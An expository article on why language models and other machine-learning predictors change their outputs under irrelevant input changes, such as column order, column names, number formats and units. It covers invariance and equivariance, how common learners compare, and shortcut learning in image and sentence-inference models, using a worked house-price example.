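# Sensitivity of machine-learning predictors to irrelevant input changes, and the case of language models on tables

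## Predictors, tables and how a language model reads them

In machine learning, a predictor is a function learned from examples. It takes a description of a case and returns a guess about something unknown, such as a price or a diagnosis. The guess should stay the same if only the presentation of the case changes, such as the order of a table's columns. Many learned predictors fail this requirement. The failure is easy to produce in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from vast amounts of text to continue a text one piece at a time. People now use them to predict numbers from tables, a task long done with statistical methods for which column order matters little or not at all.

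A small invented table shows the difference. Five houses have known prices and the sixth does not.

| House | Area (m²) | Bedrooms | Age (years) | Price (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 2 | 40 | 176 |
| 2 | 90 | 3 | 10 | 247 |
| 3 | 110 | 3 | 30 | 261 |
| 4 | 120 | 4 | 20 | 312 |
| 5 | 150 | 4 | 5 | 389 |
| 6 | 100 | 3 | 15 | ? |

Linear regression fills the gap with a weighted sum of the three features. It picks the weights that make the squared errors on the five known prices add up to as little as possible, and for these houses the result is

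price = 50 + 2 × area + 10 × bedrooms − 1 × age.

The predicted price of House 6 is 50 + 200 + 30 − 15 = 265, or 265,000 euros. The other way to predict it is to paste the table into a language model and ask for the missing price. The model will also reply with a number, quite possibly a sensible one.

If we swap the area and age columns, the regression's weights move with them. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so the answer is still 265, apart from possible rounding differences in the last decimal places. The language model receives a different text. It may well return the same price, but its construction doesn't guarantee that. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) reports a setting in which changing only the column names shifted the average error of GPT-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model, by 82%.

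### Training data, test data and error

The five houses with prices are the training data, and house 6 is a test case. The regression learns only four numbers, the constant and the three weights. Its fit is close but not perfect. For house 3, it predicts 270, but the true price is 261.

The usual summary of such misses is the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and truth:

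$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted and $y_i$ the true value for case $i$. On the five training houses the misses are 6, 3, 9, 2 and 4, so the mean absolute error is 4.8, or 4,800 euros. That figure flatters the regression, which chose its weights to fit these very prices. A fair score needs houses that played no part in the fitting. Liu and colleagues, for example, fitted their predictors on up to 4,000 rows and computed the error on 1,000 others. When the unknown is a category instead of a number, the common score is accuracy, the share of test cases that the predictor puts in the right class.

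Keeping test data unseen is harder with a language model, because its training text may already contain the table, including the answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) checked for this in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* by removing every row of one class from the examples in the prompt (the text a user sends to the model) and then asking for the labels of the removed rows. A method that learns only from the examples cannot predict a class that is missing from them, so it should score zero, as all eight classical methods did. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, recovered the missing labels of two textbook datasets almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating their data from scratch.

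### From cells to tokens

A language model takes a sequence as input, so a person or software must first write the table out as text. This step is called serialisation, and there are many ways to do it.

| Form | House 1 as text |
|---|---|
| CSV, values with commas between them | `70,2,40,176` |
| CSV after the column swap | `40,2,70,176` |
| JSON, named fields | `{"area": 70, "bedrooms": 2, "age": 40, "price": 176}` |
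| Sentences | The area is 70. The bedrooms is 2. The age is 40. The price is 176. |

The stilted sentences follow a template from *TabXLLM* (2025), a method for training language models to predict from tables. The template writes one sentence per column and joins them in column order. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) compares the row-by-row layout with one that lists each column in turn, as in "Column area: 70 90 110 120 150". The row layout keeps the facts about each house together, but the heading "area" ends up far from the last house's area. Listing by column puts every heading next to its values and spreads the facts about each house across the text.

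Next, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, punctuation marks and short strings of digits. Numbers fare oddly here. Liu and colleagues give the example of 0.1875, which OpenAI's GPT-4o handles as four tokens:

`0` | `.` | `187` | `5`

To predict 0.1875, the model has to produce these four pieces one at a time, each based on the ones before it, whereas regression computes the value all at once before printing its digits.

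Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that GPT-4o splits 922,436.38 into five tokens (`922` | `,` | `436` | `.` | `38`), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro uses ten because it splits off each digit separately. In much of Europe and Latin America, people write the same amount as 922.436,38, which GPT-4o also splits into five tokens, with the comma and point swapped. A spreadsheet's regional setting can determine which version appears in an exported file.

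Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token by a list of numbers, a vector, and revises these vectors over many layers. The step that lets one token influence another is attention. For token $i$ the network computes a weight for each token $j$ up to and including $i$ itself,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

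where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the network derives from the two tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one. The network uses them to mix information from the earlier tokens into the vector of token $i$. After the last layer it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. A token's place in the sequence affects this calculation. The cells of house 1 are the same in `70,2,40` and `40,2,70`, but the vectors and the weights will in general differ. To an ordinary transformer the table is one long line of tokens, and the grid of rows and columns is something it has to work out from commas and line breaks.

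### Learning from the prompt, from further training, or from other tables

When someone pastes the house table into a chatbot, the five priced houses serve as training data, but the model's weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way of activating what a model learned in its original training. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, changes the weights by continuing the training on examples of the task. Liu and colleagues tried both methods on GPT-4o-mini, with 10, 20 or 500 examples in the prompt for in-context learning and all 4,000 for fine-tuning.

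In in-context learning, the training rows are text in the prompt, so their order is also part of the input and might affect the answer. After fine-tuning, the prompt need only contain the new house, and the order of the training examples can matter only through its effect on the weights during training.

Neither fine-tuning nor in-context learning generalises better in every case. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models were taught the grammar of artificial languages, and fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information through each method and found that in-context learning could generalise more flexibly, with some exceptions. The two results are compatible because the first study tested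 whether models could follow a pattern they had learned, while the second tested whether they could draw new inferences from what they were given.

In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) had language models estimate house prices from examples in the prompt. The estimates improved considerably when the examples were nearby houses with similar features. Traditional methods remained strong when judged on accuracy alone.

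A tabular foundation model uses in-context learning without turning the table into text. The best-known is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They generated around 100 million artificial tables, hid some of the values in one column of each, and trained a transformer to predict them. The trained network takes a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows together and returns its predictions in a single pass, with no retraining. Each cell has its own vector, and attention runs along the cell's row and then down its column. Hollmann and colleagues chose this design so that the order of rows and columns would not matter. The version that Liu and colleagues tested doesn't use column names, so renaming a column cannot affect its predictions.

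These models have grown quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, gives the new model's limit as one million rows and 6,000 features. It ranks the model first of 89 methods on TabArena, a public leaderboard. Tabular foundation models have overtaken gradient-boosted trees there, which had been the default choice for decades. Carefully tuned ordinary neural networks still led on very large tables and on tables whose test rows come from a later period or an unfamiliar group.

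General language models are missing from tabular benchmark leaderboards. In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Çelik and Purucker, who have a commercial interest in the question because they work at Prior Labs, explain that running these models over hundreds of datasets costs too much and that many public tables are already in their training text. They grant language models one strength, which is that with 64 labelled rows or fewer, knowing what a word like "bedrooms" means can be more useful than statistics.

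### Predicting, answering and writing code

People use language models on tables in at least three ways, and column order can cause trouble in each for different reasons.

Prediction is the use described so far. The table neither contains the price of house 6 nor determines it, so even a perfect reader of tables can only estimate it. Garnelo and Czarnecki study prediction in what they call "pure inference mode", where the model receives all the training and test rows in one message and answers in one reply, without tools or fine-tuning. Any failure then comes from the model itself and not from software around it.

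Table question answering concerns what the table already settles. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, divide the questions into retrieval, where finding the right cells is enough, and reasoning, which takes further steps. "What does the house of 120 m² cost?" is retrieval, and "How much more does it cost than the oldest house?" needs some reasoning. Both have exactly one right answer, 312 and 136. Ma and colleagues point out that a lookup of this sort is equivalent to a query in SQL, the standard database language:

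`SELECT price FROM houses WHERE area = 120;`

A database returns the price, 312, wherever the price column is placed. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend SQL or a dataframe (the table object in data-analysis software) over pasted text for exact retrieval.

In the remaining use, the model writes code and a computer runs it on the data. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT works this way for some tasks, and advises users to review the code before relying on the result. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of data analysis by language models, gives them a Python tool and keeps the table out of the prompt, on the grounds that models alone are unreliable even at finding a cell. A script that refers to columns by name and fits the regression above will return 265 for either column order. But the model still chooses the method, and a different prompt may lead it to choose another.

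The uses overlap in practice. Many question-answering systems write SQL or Python as an intermediate step, and *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) includes a hybrid set-up in which the model gets the data both as text in its prompt and as a dataframe it can work on with code. A result about one use is still weak evidence about another. Liu and colleagues, for instance, explicitly exclude code-writing from their study.

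### Why an export setting can matter

Suppose two employees of a mortgage lender value house 6 with the same language model. One exports the table with the area column first, while the other puts age first or uses decimal commas. Neither file contains a mistake. If the two prices differ, nobody can say which is the lender's valuation, and a colleague who wants to reproduce either price needs the exact text given to the model as well as the data. Liu and colleagues worry that such incidental choices will worsen the existing difficulty of reproducing scientific results.

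Microsoft used to offer a COPILOT function in Excel that put a language model's reply into a spreadsheet cell. Microsoft told users to stick to ordinary formulas for any calculation "requiring accuracy or reproducibility", because a reply might change on recalculation or when the underlying model changed. The reply could therefore vary even when the input stayed the same, and sensitivity to layout would add to this variation. Microsoft removed the function on 14 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, though Copilot remains available in a side pane.

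Auditors face the same difficulty. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which American bank supervisors issued jointly in April 2026, is not binding, but it describes sound checking of a model as assessing its reliability and limitations and documenting its design, assumptions and choice of data. That record can safely omit the column order for a regression, but for a language model it would have to include how the table was serialised, down to the decimal separator. The guidance does not cover this because it excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves the controls to each bank's own risk management.

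## When a change to the input should not matter

A bank can call a changed valuation an error only after it has decided which input changes should not affect the valuation. It seems obvious that swapping two columns should not, but whether replacing the heading "age" with "X3" should matter depends on what the predictor was meant to use.

### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

Let $x$ be an input, $f$ a predictor and $G$ a set of changes that someone could make to the input, for instance all reorderings of a table's columns. The predictor is invariant under $G$ if

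$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } G \text{ and every input } x.$$

The orbit of $x$ is the set of all inputs that the changes in $G$ can produce from it. The five priced houses can be arranged in 5! = 120 orders and their three features in 3! = 6, so the orbit of the house table under both kinds of reordering contains 720 tables. An invariant predictor returns the same price for house 6 in all of them. The simulated data of Liu and colleagues had ten variables, which can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 column orders, not counting reorderings of the rows.

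Sometimes the output should change in step with the input. If we write the training prices in euros instead of thousands of euros, the regression should return 265,000 instead of 265. This property is equivariance:

$$f(gx) = g' f(x),$$

where $g'$ is the change to the output that matches $g$. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ does nothing. Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025), in *EquiTabPFN*, give an example from classification. A computer stores classes such as "red" and "blue" as numbered positions, and it should not matter which class comes first. If we swap the two positions in the training labels, the predicted probabilities should swap too, so that "red" keeps its probability.

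Equivariance is desirable for accuracy as well as tidiness. Suppose the data have no preferred class order, and the error measure is strictly convex and treats all classes alike. Arbel and colleagues proved that the predictor with the lowest expected error is then equivariant, provided the family of available predictors is rich enough.

### Choices of description and facts about the world

Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, take from physics the distinction between passive and active symmetries. A passive symmetry comes from a choice in how the investigator records the data, such as the units or the order of a list. It holds exactly and needs no experiment to confirm it. An active symmetry concerns a change to the thing itself. For example, rotating a protein leaves its electrostatic energy the same, but this is an empirical claim that could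 have turned out false. Counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a prediction would stay the same if some attribute of the case had been different, also concerns active changes.

Their formal definition treats two descriptions as interchangeable only if each contains enough information to be translated into the other. This condition matters for prediction because, without it, deleting the area column would count as an irrelevant change. The deletion doesn't change the true price of House 6, but nobody expects an equally good guess without the area. An irrelevant change must therefore preserve both the correct answer and the information that bears on it.

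For a change not to matter, everything relevant also has to change together. In an example from Villar and colleagues, the motion of a double pendulum on springs does not depend on which way we draw the coordinate axes, as long as we re-express gravity in the new axes along with the positions and momenta. If the model has no input for gravity, the symmetry seems to fail, so an apparent failure of symmetry can be a sign of a missing input. When the researchers let a model learn one unknown vector along with its weights, that vector ended up within 0.00016 radians of the true direction of gravity.

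### Reordering the training rows and the query

The definition of invariance above treats the predictor as finished. A learner has to produce it first, from a dataset. Write $A(D)(x)$ for the prediction that learner $A$ makes for query $x$ after training on dataset $D$. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, call a learner equivariant under $G$ if

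$$A\big(\{(g x_i, y_i)\}\big)(g x) = A\big(\{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)(x)$$

for every dataset, every query and every $g$ in $G$. The same $g$ acts on every training row and on the query. The prediction itself stays put, so in the terminology used here this is invariance under a joint change.

Swapping area and age in all six houses leaves the regression's prediction at 265, as before. If we swap them in house 6 alone, the old formula receives an area of 15 and an age of 100:

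50 + 2 × 15 + 10 × 3 − 100 = 10.

The regression predicts a price of 10,000 euros because its input describes a 15 m² house that is a century old, so the prediction is not a failure of invariance.

In a JSON row such as `{"age": 15, "bedrooms": 3, "area": 100}`, each value is labeled with its field name, so we can reorder the fields in a single row, such as the query, without changing what it means. Bare comma-separated values are identified only by their position, so a test that reorders the columns has to do so in every row.

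Many learners use random numbers in training, so two runs on identical data may disagree. For these learners, the requirement is that transforming the data leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that this holds for networks with suitable random starting weights.

### When row order carries no information

Column order is just the recorder's choice, but ignoring row order requires an assumption about where the rows came from. Let $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ be row $i$ with its label. The rows are exchangeable if their joint probability $p(z_1, \ldots, z_n)$ is the same for every reordering. Independent draws from one population, the case Arbel and colleagues appeal to, are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

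For the six houses, the probability of a price $y$ for house 6, given all the rest, is

$$p(y \mid x_6, z_1, \ldots, z_5) = \frac{p(z_1, \ldots, z_5, (x_6, y))}{\int p(z_1, \ldots, z_5, (x_6, y'))\, dy'}.$$

Reordering the first five rows changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the probability stays the same. Since this probability contains all the information in the data about the price, the best prediction does not depend on the order of the training rows, whatever measure of error we choose.

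The assumption that row order doesn't matter fails for a time series. If monthly sales were 10, 12 and 14, a sensible forecast is 16, but if the same numbers came in reverse order, it is 8. Adding a column for the month makes the row order redundant again, much as adding the gravity vector restored the pendulum's symmetry.

The order of the rows in the house table may carry information. The five known prices ascend from 176 to 389, so anyone who took the order as a clue would expect house 6 to cost more than 389. That inference is correct if a clerk sorted the file by price and then blanked the last entry, but worthless if the order is a coincidence. It is impossible to tell which happened from the numbers alone.

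### Which learners are invariant to what

The table below shows whether common learners' predictions stay the same under six changes, each applied to the training rows and the query together. "Yes" means that the prediction stays the same apart from small rounding differences. "Over runs" means that individual training runs may give different results, but the distribution of results stays the same. All entries assume raw inputs with no automatic rescaling, and the neural network is fully connected, meaning that every input feeds every unit of the first layer.

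| Learner | Row order | Column order | Renaming | Units | Monotone rescaling | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ridge | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Lasso | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| k-nearest neighbours | except for ties | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Decision tree | yes | except for ties | yes | yes | almost | no |
| Neural network | over runs | over runs | yes | no | no | depends on the training method |

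**Renaming.** These learners receive a grid of numbers without headings, so a new name cannot reach them.

**Row order.** Least squares (the linear regression used so far), ridge and lasso all minimise a sum over rows, which is the same in any order. A decision tree repeatedly splits the rows into two groups by a threshold on one column and predicts the average of the final group, which doesn't depend on row order either. Neural networks usually train on shuffled batches, so changing the row order acts like changing the random seed.

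The k-nearest-neighbours method predicts the average label of the $k$ training rows closest to the query. *Nearest Neighbors*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, warns that the result depends on the order of the training data when two rows with different labels tie for the last place among the $k$ neighbours. If we compare houses by area alone and use one neighbour, house 6, at 100 m², is equally far from houses 2 and 3, so the prediction is 247 or 261 depending on the order of the rows.

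**Column order.** Reordering the columns does not change a linear model's predictions, because each weight moves with its column, or those of a distance-based model, because a distance is a sum over columns. A network's starting weights are drawn from the same distribution for every column, which is why *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) can treat gradient descent on fully connected networks as equivariant under permutations. Column order can affect a tree only when two splits are equally good. In the house table, the best first split separates houses 1 to 3 from houses 4 and 5, and "area below 115" and "bedrooms below 3.5" both do this. For a house of 130 m² with three bedrooms, a tree with that single split predicts 350.5 by the area rule and 228 by the bedroom rule. According to NeuroData's *Source code for sktree.tree._classes*, its tree software shuffles the features at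 every split and picks at random among equally good splits, unless the user fixes the seed.

These effects can be tiny in practice. Liu and colleagues measured them for random forests, which average the predictions of many randomised trees. Reordering the columns changed the average error by 0.01%. Reordering the rows changed it by 0.15%, about as much as using a new random seed on unchanged data (0.14%).

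**Units.** Measure age in months instead of years, and least squares replaces the weight −1 with −1/12. The prediction is still 265. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The old weight for age adds 1 to the second sum and the new one only 1/144, so ridge shrinks the effect of age less when the column is in months, and the prediction moves. The lasso penalises absolute values instead of squares, and the contribution falls from 1 to 1/12. *Ridge Regression*, a set of notes on a standard statistics textbook, gives this as the reason for standardising the inputs first, which means rescaling each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

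A nearest-neighbour prediction can change when the unit of a feature changes. With $k = 2$ and age in years, the two houses closest to house 6 are houses 2 and 3, and their average price is 254. With age in months, differences in age dominate the distance, so house 4 replaces house 3 and the prediction rises to 279.5, even though the houses are the same. Standardising the features gives a prediction of 254 with either unit, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the unit.

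Rescaling also requires a choice of method, which can affect the result. In a teaching example from Turcotte's *Scaling* (2025), standardising the number of rooms and the floor area changes which house is nearest, and the predicted price drops from $520,000 to $390,000. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) shows that the share of each answer in a yes-or-no column affects the column's coefficient in ridge and lasso regression, and that this effect depends on the rescaling method. Other scalings reduce the effect but make the estimates more variable.

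**Monotone rescaling.** Replacing area by its logarithm keeps the order of the houses but changes the spacing, so regressions, distances and networks give different results. Trees are mostly unaffected, since any split of the training houses by area can also be made by log area. However, the exact threshold between two houses can change. In the mailing-list thread *Decision tree results sometimes different with scaled data* (2019), one contributor points out that the software puts the threshold at the midpoint between neighbouring values, which a rescaling can move. In a tree that splits on area alone until each training house has its own group, the threshold between houses 2 and 3 is 100 m², and under the usual "less than or equal" rule house 6 joins house 2 and is predicted at 247. On the logarithmic scale the midpoint corresponds to √(90 × 110) ≈ 99.5 m², so house 6 joins house 3 and is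 predicted at 261.

A rotation replaces the columns with mixtures of them, such as (area + age)/√2 and (area − age)/√2. It preserves distances and sums of squares, so nearest neighbours, least squares and ridge return the same predictions. It does not preserve sums of absolute values, so the lasso's predictions can change. A tree's predictions can also change, because a tree that could split on area now has to split on a mixture of area and age. For neural networks, the effect depends on the training method. Li and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights is equivariant under rotation, while the optimiser Adam is guaranteed to be equivariant only under reordering columns and flipping signs.

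Rotating a table replaces its columns with mixtures of them. This does not happen to real spreadsheets, but it shows that an invariance can do harm. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) rotated a set of benchmark tables at random, and neural networks, which had been behind, overtook the trees. The paper's explanation is that columns such as age and weight carry meaning individually, and a learner that treats all mixtures alike cannot use that meaning. In the same test in the first *TabPFN* paper (2022), the tree program LightGBM lost most of its predictive accuracy, a plain network was unaffected and TabPFN did slightly worse.

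Li and colleagues give a simple example of how rotation equivariance can make a learner worse. Each input has 100 entries, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Adding up the entries always gives the right answer. But a rotation-equivariant learner's predictions depend on the query only through its inner products with the training inputs. If the query's non-zero entry is in a position that no training example used, these products are all zero whether the entry is +1 or −1, so the learner can only guess. After 50 training examples, at least half of the positions are still unused.

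### Hard cases

The answer to "What does the first house in the table cost?" is 176, but it becomes 389 if we reverse the rows. This question depends on the row order, so a model that gave the same answer to both versions would get at least one wrong. The answer to "What does the house of 120 m² cost?" is 312 in any order. A test of invariance is also meaningful only if the question has a single right answer. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, found that the question "Where is the 16S21E21G001S?" in an existing benchmark could mean a county or a pair of coordinates, so they rewrote it to ask for the county.

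Rounding is a borderline case. Liu and colleagues round their inputs from 15 decimal places to 10, and note in a footnote that this loses some precision. Their outcome is a weighted sum of ten variables with weights between 0 and 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Rounding changes each variable by at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and the sum by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 200 million times smaller than the noise. It is reasonable to require that the prediction change by a similarly negligible amount. Requiring it not to change at all would be too strict, because a long enough chain of tiny changes leads from any number to any other, so only a predictor that always gives the same answer could meet that requirement.

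Wolff and Hulsebos tested language models on damaged tables, with missing values, duplicated entries and altered structure. Suppose that house 3 appears twice. A person asked how many houses the table lists would spot the duplicate and count it once. Least squares uses both rows, which moves its prediction for house 6 from 265 to about 264.8. The tables with and without the repeated row are not interchangeable, since two houses may really have the same area, age and price. Giving the same answer for both means repairing the table, which takes judgement about what its author intended. If a value is missing and nothing else in the table determines it, the right response may be to point out the gap. Wolff and Hulsebos therefore also checked whether the models acknowledged such problems.

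Rewording an instruction should not change a model's answer if the new wording asks for the same thing, but it is debatable whether a prompt with a different emphasis does. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on pairs of sentences, asking whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs and the three permitted labels stayed the same while the prompt varied. One prompt was neutral, and the others stressed implication, contradiction or uncertainty. Qwen3-4B detected 81% of the contradictions with the neutral prompt, 97% with the prompt that stressed contradiction and 54% with the one that stressed uncertainty. About a quarter of the pairs received different labels under different prompts.

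Each pair has one correct label, so by that standard the model should have ignored the emphasis. Its accuracy barely changed with the contradiction prompt but fell from 86% to 75% with the uncertainty prompt. But a user may stress contradictions because missing one would have serious consequences, and then a model that reports more of them is following the instruction. Kim and colleagues take this view and treat prompts as a way to control the model. They wrote the prompts by hand and did not test paraphrases of each one, so the experiment does not show whether the effects came from the emphasis or from the particular wording.

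### Do names belong to the task?

Replacing "age" with "X3" leaves every number in the table alone, but a reader can no longer tell that the column is about age. Whether a prediction may depend on such a change is the main dispute over what sensitivity proves. The case that Liu and colleagues make against language models comes down to this:

1. In data fitting, the answer depends on the numbers. The names of the variables are no part of the task.
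2. A competent learner separates what bears on the task from what does not, so an irrelevant change moves its predictions no more than its own randomness would.
3. Changing only the names moves the predictions of language models by more than that.
4. Language models therefore lack basic competence at learning from data.

Liu and colleagues put the last step more cautiously, as a question their results raise. As a comparison, they add that nobody would trust a calculator that gave even a slightly different sum when the same numbers were entered in a different order.

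The obvious objection to the first premise is that an expert who can read the headings has a large advantage over the regression. The regression has to estimate four numbers from five prices, while the expert already knows that larger houses usually cost more. Çelik and Purucker conceded that language models have this advantage on tables with few labelled rows. Liu and colleagues themselves cite work in which language models used the meaning of feature names to choose useful features.

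*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) supports the objection with a general result about equivariant networks. When such a network is trained with an invariant loss, gradient descent makes the same weight updates however each training example is oriented, so any information in the orientation is lost. By analogy, a predictor that is invariant to all renaming avoids being misled by names, but it also cannot learn anything from the word "age".

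Liu and colleagues changed the column names "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on in data they had simulated with random weights. Neither set of names reveals anything about those weights. Both number the columns in the same order, so any hint in the numbering would be common to both. Prior knowledge cannot justify a different prediction, so the first premise is true for this swap and the objection fails. Yet the swap produced the 82% shift in GPT-4o-mini's error mentioned earlier. This result does not show how much informative names help or harm predictions.

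The second premise is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues used nearest neighbours as one of their classical comparisons but did not test a change of units. Switching one column from years to months could have made that method fail too. Statisticians would generally say that the method needs standardised inputs, not that it is incompetent at learning from data. scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling* gives the same advice, so the weakness has a standard remedy. In the language models, Liu and colleagues found no clear pattern in how sensitivity varied with the number of examples, the training method or the distribution of the data, so a user has no comparable way to correct for it in advance.

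The calculator comparison is also limited because a set of numbers has only one correct sum, whereas ten noisy examples with ten variables are compatible with many reasonable predictions. Still, no knowledge could justify switching between these predictions because of the name "First_Variable", so the model's sensitivity to the swap is a defect. Whether this defect amounts to incompetence depends partly on its size. After fine-tuning, the same swap changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by only about 2%.

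## Spurious correlations learned from training data

Most research on predictors that rely on the wrong features is about features that predicted the label in the training data. In the house table, for example, the row number has a correlation of 0.98 with the price, which may be a coincidence. A regression on the row number alone misses the five known prices by only 13,000 euros on average. It predicts 424,000 euros for house 6, while the prediction from area, bedrooms and age is 265,000 euros.

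Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write the statistical part of the idea as

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y),$$

where $Y$ is the label and $A$ some attribute of the input. The row number satisfies this, but so does the area. Calling a correlation spurious adds a judgement that the predictor should not rely on it, because the link may break in the data that matter. Shortcut learning is the habit of picking up such links: the model adopts a rule that works on data like its training data and fails elsewhere.

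### Image backgrounds and textures

Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a network can score well by detecting grass. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured this reliance on backgrounds by cutting objects out of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and pasting them onto other backgrounds. With nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40 to 50% accuracy.

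That shows the backgrounds are informative. To test whether ordinary networks use them, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Both sets contain the same pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy reflects what the background reveals about the class. Accuracy was lower on random backgrounds by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on images with random backgrounds by 17.3 points, but lowered it on the original photographs, where the background does help identify the object.

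Newer models still have the problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects placed against backgrounds increasingly distant in meaning from the object. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. On some backgrounds, more often scenes with people or man-made things, accuracy instead rose with distance. The decline also depends on measuring distance by how image classifiers arrange the classes. Distances taken from a dictionary of word relations gave curves of a different shape.

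A related claim, that image networks rely on texture more than shape, has held up less well. Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, for example a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks, then the usual kind for images, tended to go by texture and people by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture covered the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches, which destroys local shape. After the same shuffling, people kept 76% of their accuracy, and the same network trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

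One experiment removes a cue to test whether a model needs it, and the other puts cues in conflict to test which one the model follows. A network could lose little accuracy without texture and still follow texture when the cues conflict.

### Shared words in language inference

The best-known case in language involves the task described earlier, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. In MNLI, the usual training set for this task, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time where it applies. However, the rule wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

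McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used templates to build HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The rule that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, an early transformer from Google. All four were almost always right on that half, but their accuracy on the other half was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced these errors.

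The lopsided training data cannot be the whole explanation. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same MNLI data. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"), their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The data therefore did not determine how a model handled such pairs, which depended on chance in training.

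A model does not use every correlation in its training data. In MNLI, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second raises the odds of a contradiction about tenfold. Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to remove such patterns while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the predictions changed. They found that neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a successor with more thorough pretraining, relied on the pattern above.

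Larger language models do better on HANS, but unevenly. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested models released in 2023 on three versions of the rule. The second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of it ("The doctor near the actor danced" followed by "The actor danced"), or copies a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "The artist slept"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers where the rule misleads, with no worked examples in the prompt.

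| Model | Same words | Unbroken stretch | Whole clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on clauses to 94.0 and lowered its score on stretches to 61.3.

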